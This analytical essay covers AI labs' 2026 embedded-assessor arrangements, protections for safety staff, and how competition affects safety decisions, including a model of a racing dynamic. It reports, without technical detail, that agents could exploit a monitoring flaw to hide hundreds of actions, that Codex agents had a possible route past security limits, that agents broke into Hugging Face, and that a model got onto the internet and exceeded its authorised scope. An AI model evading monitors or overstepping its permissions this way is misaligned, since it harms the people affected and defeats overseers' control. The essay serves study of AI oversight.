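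An embedded assessor belongs to an outside organisation but has continuing, employee-like access to the company, so she can follow up a surprising result without negotiating for each document. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the idea in a September 2026 essay, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On 12 September, Sam Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its principles for assessors ten days later, and that these included time for the company to fix problems before anyone published them.

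### The summer pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that stayed in the building.

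In a pilot review, external evaluators found a flaw in OpenAI's AI monitoring system that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of their actions. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security limits and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

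Two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier, without success. The outsiders were more successful, but they arrived just after the Hugging Face breach, when executives were far more willing to listen. They also presented specific exploits, which are harder to dismiss than a general warning. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee who spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic also found several new vulnerabilities. Skilled attackers usually find something, so these results don't show that either company's monitoring was unusually weak.

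OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR said the company redacted some findings, according to Hindustan Times. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two organisations could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more openness next time. A redaction is much worse for readers when the assessor can't describe it, because they can't judge whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

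### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. One of its sources said Anthropic then became more open in negotiations. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries the Reuters report, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

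METR's staff are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Excluding architectures could matter a great deal, because an assessor would want to know early about any design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read. METR could still study how readable a finished model's reasoning is, but it might not learn about such a design until the model existed. Anthropic's concern about leaks is also reasonable, since a competitor could copy a good architecture after one conversation.

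Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News. A worried engineer can therefore speak to an assessor without treating it as an accusation. The engineer might mention a safeguard that a manager rejected, and METR could ask about it because its remit includes the company's practices.

Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside assessors, and so far only METR is in the highest. Assessors in the middle tier see less than METR does but can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report and needs approval to publish.

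METR published reviews of two sections of that Risk Report, on 20 October and 5 November. The first appeared only five days after Anthropic announced the agreement, so it is probably weak evidence of what employee-like access adds.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the agreements pilots.

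Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own safeguards and whether the company would notice, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the survey METR proposed. Transluce will review the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, so its job resembles the second line more than the third.

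| Assessor | What it may see | Whom it reports to | What it may publish | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what risk assessment teams see, except customer data, privileged information and architectures | The public | Its findings, with narrow redactions it can dispute | No end date reported |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a Risk Report | Anthropic | What Anthropic approves | One review, perhaps with more access later |
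| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | Internal code and documents, some technical staff | OpenAI | A broad summary, with redactions they could not disclose | Three weeks |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | The public, in two reports | Its conclusions, with redactions it can discuss | Four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | The board's Safety and Security Committee, and the public | Findings about released models, with redactions | Six weeks |

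Transluce has the clearest way to bypass OpenAI's management. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the committee may be the only independent reader of those results. OpenAI decides on each request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what the company refused.

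The rules for talking to employees are more restrictive. OpenAI chooses the staff whom Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with an awkward finding therefore has to let the company know that she wants to talk, shortly after it dismissed three researchers in a dispute over contacts with outsiders, and some will decide not to.

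Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Checking rumours before publishing them is reasonable, but the rule gives OpenAI some control over which employee accounts become public. According to thezvi, Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. By that description, OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's September promise, although the pilots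 could lead to something closer to it. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, said he had asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements when Altman had already made the commitment, and that nobody had a good answer.

thezvi objects that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is what an internal auditor would do. Apollo might discover that a monitor misses deception, but it has no assignment to find out whether someone warned of this last spring and what happened to the warning.

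### Protecting people who work for the company

Most safety findings will still come from employees, and outside assessors can't protect them from their managers. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) suggests copying some protections from independent government agencies. Governors of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the President can remove them only for cause. The bank also earns its own income, so Congress can't punish it through the annual budget.

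Caputo would give members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Preparedness team similar protection from dismissal. The board would have to ratify their appointments, and a separate fund would pay for their work. He doesn't propose a term length, but he complains that yearly rotation leaves the advisory group little institutional memory. Yearly rotation also gives members little job security, because someone who objects to a launch may soon need the same executives to renew her appointment.

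The fund is feasible for a company of OpenAI's size. A $400 million investment returning 5 per cent a year would cover a team that costs $20 million a year. The fund would have to exclude OpenAI shares, or the team would still profit from a successful launch.

Caputo concedes that protected safety staff could obstruct executives and use resources that might otherwise bring people the benefits of AI sooner. For similar reasons, American courts have become less willing to accept independent agencies. Formal independence can also fail when people try to use it, as when OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman in November 2023. Within days he had returned and the board was being replaced. Caputo therefore thinks companies would still need outside regulation.

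### Capture, leaks, delay and responsibility

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who assesses them, so an assessor who wants another invitation has a reason to be polite. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it doesn't need developers' fees. The prospect of another assessment can also influence an assessor. Transluce hopes to begin a larger assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, and the two sides will probably be settling the details while Transluce writes its report on the first one.

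Neither CNA nor Transluce describes a rule for ending an assessment early. The companies admitted the assessors voluntarily and control the assessors' accounts, so they could presumably end an assessment at any time. OpenAI could more easily let a short pilot expire.

The companies fear that assessors will carry secrets to rivals. METR has had two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Keeping devices on site, as OpenAI did in the summer, reduces the risk of leaks without hiding anything from assessors. They could still remember a model's architecture, so to protect that, a company has to rely on contracts, vetting or withholding the design from them.

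Assessments can also take too long to affect a launch. A six-week assessment that started on the day OpenAI first disclosed its concern about Astra would have ended 15 days after the model's release began. Continuing access helps because the assessor already knows the systems when a new model arrives, but she still needs enough time. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach spent only six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

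Managers may also relax once somebody else is checking. Suppose a company's tests catch 80 per cent of dangerous flaws, and an outside assessor catches half of the rest. Together they miss 10 per cent. If the company's staff become less careful and catch only 60 per cent, the two together miss 20 per cent, as many as the company missed before the assessor came. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessments do not replace internal safety processes or corporate governance. Under the three lines model, too, the operating teams stay responsible however many people inspect their work.

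### What law and the White House accord add

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that stopped cooperating would mainly risk embarrassment. OpenAI presented its November pilots as support for its commitment to independent assessments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge, and worries that the company is retreating to the accord's weaker promise.

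The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what this means. A developer and an assessor who disagree about access can therefore both cite the code. Charnock and colleagues propose a classification of access levels that could make it more precise.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. A yearly audit would come too late to stop most launches, but it could check whether a company had followed its own procedures. OpenAI's current pilots do not check this. Because the law requires the audits, a developer also could not respond to an unwelcome report by ending them altogether.

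## What competition does to safety decisions

Competition can change what a company does with a safety idea even if nobody there cares less about safety. For example, an outside assessor can tell a developer's board that a model isn't ready, but the board will also want to know when its competitors plan to launch.

Competition makes delay more expensive, so a safeguard has to prevent more harm to justify it. In the earlier example, a week's delay that cost $100 million made sense only if the chance of a $1 billion harm was above 1 in 10. If a rival is about to launch and the same week costs $200 million, the chance has to be above 1 in 5. A warning that would have stopped the launch last year may no longer be enough to stop it, even with the same evidence.

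A close race also leaves less time for review. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains this with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI is no more capable than its safety research can handle. Racing brings each new level of capability sooner, so researchers have less time to study current models. More capable models can speed up safety research, as Anthropic's automated researchers did, but someone still has to check their work.

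Secrecy limits who can take part in safety decisions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between countries would encourage secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder. Companies have similar reasons to restrict information. Anthropic doesn't show METR its model architectures, and since July most Anthropic staff have received Risk Reports with some passages removed. These restrictions may be sensible, but they exclude people who might have noticed a mistake. In the earlier example, cutting the number of independent reviewers from five to two would raise the chance that all of them miss a danger from about 0.03% to 4%.

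Finally, pressure may move decisions up to fewer people, which is the effect that organisational researchers have studied most.

### Threat rigidity

*Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) argues that people, groups and organisations respond to threats in much the same way. They pay attention to less information and get it through fewer channels. Control passes to fewer people, higher in the hierarchy, who tend to do what they already know how to do. This can work well if the threat is familiar. At an AI company that grew by launching products quickly, the familiar response to a rival's new model would be another quick launch.

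Staw and colleagues relied on earlier research, much of it on stress and small groups, rather than new data. *Downsizing changes in the work environment for creativity* (Amabile and Conti, 1999) applied the theory to a large technology company before, during and after it cut its workforce. Employees reported less creativity and less support for it during the cuts, and both recovered modestly afterwards. This fits the theory, but people who fear for their jobs have other reasons to stop proposing ideas. The leading AI developers are also growing, so *Managerial autism* (Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) offers a closer case. It examined Australian firms that grew rapidly between 2005 and 2010 and whose stresses came largely from inside the firms.

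The theory is popular but not very well tested. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of work on it and found that researchers had often strayed from its core arguments and done little to develop it. It remains unclear which threats make organisations rigid and under what conditions.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 only partly fits the theory. In July the company put its safety teams under one vice president, which concentrated control. A month later it told staff on duty to pause suspicious training runs themselves, which spread control. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) argues that the principles of high-reliability organisations can make responses less rigid, and the duty to pause resembles a practice of those organisations. A developer that wants junior staff to keep the power to pause runs in a crisis probably has to write the rule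 beforehand, because executives under pressure are unlikely to think of giving power away.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

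Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In an example with five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ µ, or 0.005. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to the team, which equals s here. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only in the one case in five where the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is 0.01 ÷ 5, or 0.002. A team therefore gains by cutting safety as long as 0.005 × s is more than 0.002, and the teams stop when s has fallen to 0.4. The chance of a disaster is then 60 per cent.

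With two teams, each would have won half the time, so the same cut loses a team 0.005. The team gains no more than that from the cut, so both teams stay completely safe. In general, n teams settle at a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1. Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be.

The result changes if every team knows how capable the others are, because the leader then has to consider that the team just behind could overtake it by cutting precautions. If the leader is ahead by ∆, it can choose a safety level of up to ∆ ÷ e before overtaking becomes worthwhile for the second team. With e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which leaves a 90 per cent chance of a disaster, while a leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe. The closest races are therefore the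 most dangerous, but teams can react to a close race only if they know they are in one.

In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take more risks. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three cases, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
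|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge raises the risk in every row, though only slightly for five bitter rivals, who are already taking large risks. But if µ falls to 1, the risk for two teams with e = 0.5 is lower when everything is public (42 per cent) than when each team knows only its own capability (56 per cent). Adding teams can also reduce the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner will probably be strong enough not to need shortcuts.

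These percentages aren't estimates of the real chance of a disaster. They depend most on the assumption that one team wins and the others get nothing from their own work, but several AI companies have sold competing models for years. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows a team down. Some precautions barely do, and good monitoring may let a company use its agents for more work. In the model, each team chooses only once, so it can't build trust or retaliate, and no customers or regulators punish carelessness. The model also has a disaster hurt every team equally. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the breach hurt OpenAI more than it hurt its rivals, which gives a company more reason for caution than a team in the model has.

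Later models support some of these findings. *To regulate or not* (2019) also finds that larger groups are riskier, because they are more likely to include at least one team that ignores safety and wins. If each team has a 10 per cent chance of being reckless, 19 per cent of two-team races and 41 per cent of five-team races will include at least one reckless team. In long races, though, reckless teams become rare if others are likely enough to catch them ignoring safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model to companies that promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, which should reduce how much a company loses if a rival wins.

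Knowledge of rivals may also help. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The result probably differs because their firms can respond to each other over time. A company has little reason to keep to a slower pace if it can't tell whether its rival is doing the same.

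In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger comes from developers knowing how capable their rivals are. Knowing how careful their rivals are could instead reassure developers that they don't need to cut corners on safety. An embedded assessor could in principle confirm that a developer monitors its training runs without revealing how capable its new AI system is. In practice, rivals can usually learn about both a developer's precautions and its system's capabilities from its published safety tests.

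### Airline profits and accidents

No one has enough data on AI accidents to test these models, but economists have studied a related question in aviation. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly among smaller carriers. An airline short of money can save on maintenance and training for some time before passengers notice.

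The link between profits and safety was modest. Accident rates kept falling after Congress opened the airline industry to much freer competition in 1978, so better aircraft, training and regulation evidently outweighed any harm from lower profits. Rose also measured profits rather than competition, and competition is only one of the things that reduce profits. Bad managers might both lose money and neglect maintenance, which would link low profits to accidents even if one didn't cause the other. Accidents are also so rare that a careless airline can go years without one.

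The airline comparison is less reassuring for AI than it looks. American airlines competed under a regulator that could ground their aircraft, and even when they cut corners they stayed above a legal minimum, whereas AI developers mostly set their own minimum safety standards. An AI developer can also lose a great deal of money while investors willingly supply more. Rose's result would be most relevant to a smaller developer that is falling behind and running out of cash.

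### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of the original GPT-4o into about a week that May. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. OpenAI presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests a motive for the hurry but doesn't prove it.

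The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Automation can make up for a shorter testing period if it finds the same problems faster. Testers with a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular danger in any given week would have a 94 per cent chance of finding it in 26 weeks. An automatic test that already looks for that danger might find it in an afternoon, but it could miss one that nobody has thought of. OpenAI seems to have recognised this. In the Preparedness Framework it published the same month, it said that more frequent launches needed tests that scale, along with periodic "deep dives" to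 check that those tests still worked.

Both newspapers relied mainly on unnamed sources, and competition wasn't the only reason for the pace of releases. OpenAI wrote in the framework that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it could launch them more often. Still, the executives who received the emailed warning about monitoring in 2026 said they went ahead because of the release schedule. Their explanation is more direct evidence of schedule pressure than either newspaper report, although it doesn't show how much of the pressure came from rivals.

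### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework has a clause for the case in which another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements for that kind of capability, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
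- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The argument behind the clause is reasonable for deliberate misuse. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a strict filter at OpenAI will annoy legitimate users and stop few attacks. The argument is much weaker for models that act without permission. A rival's badly supervised agents don't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to break out of a test environment, so weakening OpenAI's supervision would add a second danger.

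The third condition sets a low minimum. A company whose filter blocks 95 per cent of attacks could weaken it to 55 per cent if a rival's blocks only 50. The first condition would have to prevent that, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. The requirement to acknowledge the change publicly is probably a better restraint, because executives would have to explain the decision to employees, customers and regulators. Rivals can also affect decisions without anyone invoking the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it reviews a launch.

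Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. In February 2026, Version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

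The old pledge had always allowed exceptions. GovAI points out that the first version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", while the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. That exception was in a footnote, and many people had understood the pledge as binding. Anthropic had previously planned for strong safeguards that it might relax if others were careless, but in the new version it promises more modest ones and will add to them if it has a clear lead or if its competitors are careful.

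| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that strong case | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it does |
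| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one is careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row follows from the other three and from Anthropic's general statement about pausing. The situation it describes may also be the most likely, since American developers are rarely far apart. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is greatest when a developer has a narrow lead over a team willing to take risks.

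Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI first reacted badly to Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause, but later accepted much of the change. They argue that it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Anthropic now recommends some measures, such as strong protection against theft by governments, to the whole industry but doesn't promise to achieve them alone. However, Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it wouldn't follow. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could force it to stop.

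Being honest about a weak commitment helps outsiders, but employees still lose a rule they could cite. Under the old policy, a researcher who thought the safeguards were inadequate could point to a rule that seemed to require a pause. Under the new one, she may also have to show that competitors are careful or far behind, which she usually can't know. Williams and Freund suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals. They also think a company so worried about collective action problems should push harder for regulation.

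### Decisions to slow down

Competitive pressure does not always override safety concerns. In late September 2026, in a close race with its competitors, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished or nearly finished product, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, which made the decision easier, and another incident after the Hugging Face breach would have been unusually damaging. Reuters' account doesn't make clear whether a review committee recommended the decision or an executive made it alone.

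In September, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one bypassed safeguards and got onto the internet. The pause was broader than its two-week pause in August. OpenAI says the September pause hurt it competitively, and it has called for common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind faster ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

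Anthropic's delay in November is different because, according to Dario Amodei, no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and put more than 100 additional employees on safety projects. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new models. Delaying training is a stronger step than pausing release in one respect, since a model can be dangerous inside the company before any customer uses it.

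None of the situations in Anthropic's policy obviously required this delay. The company evidently can slow down without a rule requiring it, though choosing a limited delay is easier than accepting one that lasts until somebody solves a hard problem. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would cut it nearly in half. Mathur puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If all the American developers waited six weeks, none would fall behind the others, and they would lose between an eighth and a quarter of their lead over China.

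Many employees want some form of industry-wide slowdown, including those who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition at OpenAI. Amodei and Altman have endorsed the general idea. Altman said the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but was worth it to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). These endorsements make it safer for employees to say the same thing at work. But an executive can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to go first, so the endorsements don't determine whether a particular warning will stop a launch.

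### When rivalry helps

Companies also compete for people, customers and political trust, and safety can help them win all three. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. He says other companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates have told them about it.

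This would be an unusually good route for a safety idea, because it reaches a rival's executives without passing through that company's managers. However, Amodei offers no figures, and his company benefits from the story. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other employers about its importance. Recruitment also favors practices that candidates can see. A published framework might attract applicants, while better monitoring of internal test runs might not, even if it prevented more harm.

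thezvi's larger objection is that Anthropic stays near the front of the race in order to lead on safety, and so encourages others to speed up as well. Amodei acknowledges this tension. He thinks that a leading company can pull others up with more force, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that the method still works to some extent from behind. If so, an extra month's lead has to improve other companies' safety by enough to make up for the month they lose, and nobody has measured either effect.

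Customers and investors could punish a careless company if they could recognise one. They notice a break-in at another firm, but they are less likely to notice that a developer tested a model for one week instead of four. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 per cent on the day it announced its six-week delay, two weeks after it went public. The Business Times notes that the shares were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution. It does suggest that they didn't see the delay as a disaster.

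The prospect of regulation may be a stronger influence. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public concern have made safety laws more likely. A company that expects such a law has reason to adopt the safeguards early and to help write the rules. It may also favour rules that are easier for it to meet than for its competitors, so its support doesn't prove that a rule is good.

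Anthropic's proposals give a rough idea of how much competition restrains it. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using the model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic has accepted alone is less than a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Anthropic describes its shorter wait as experimental.
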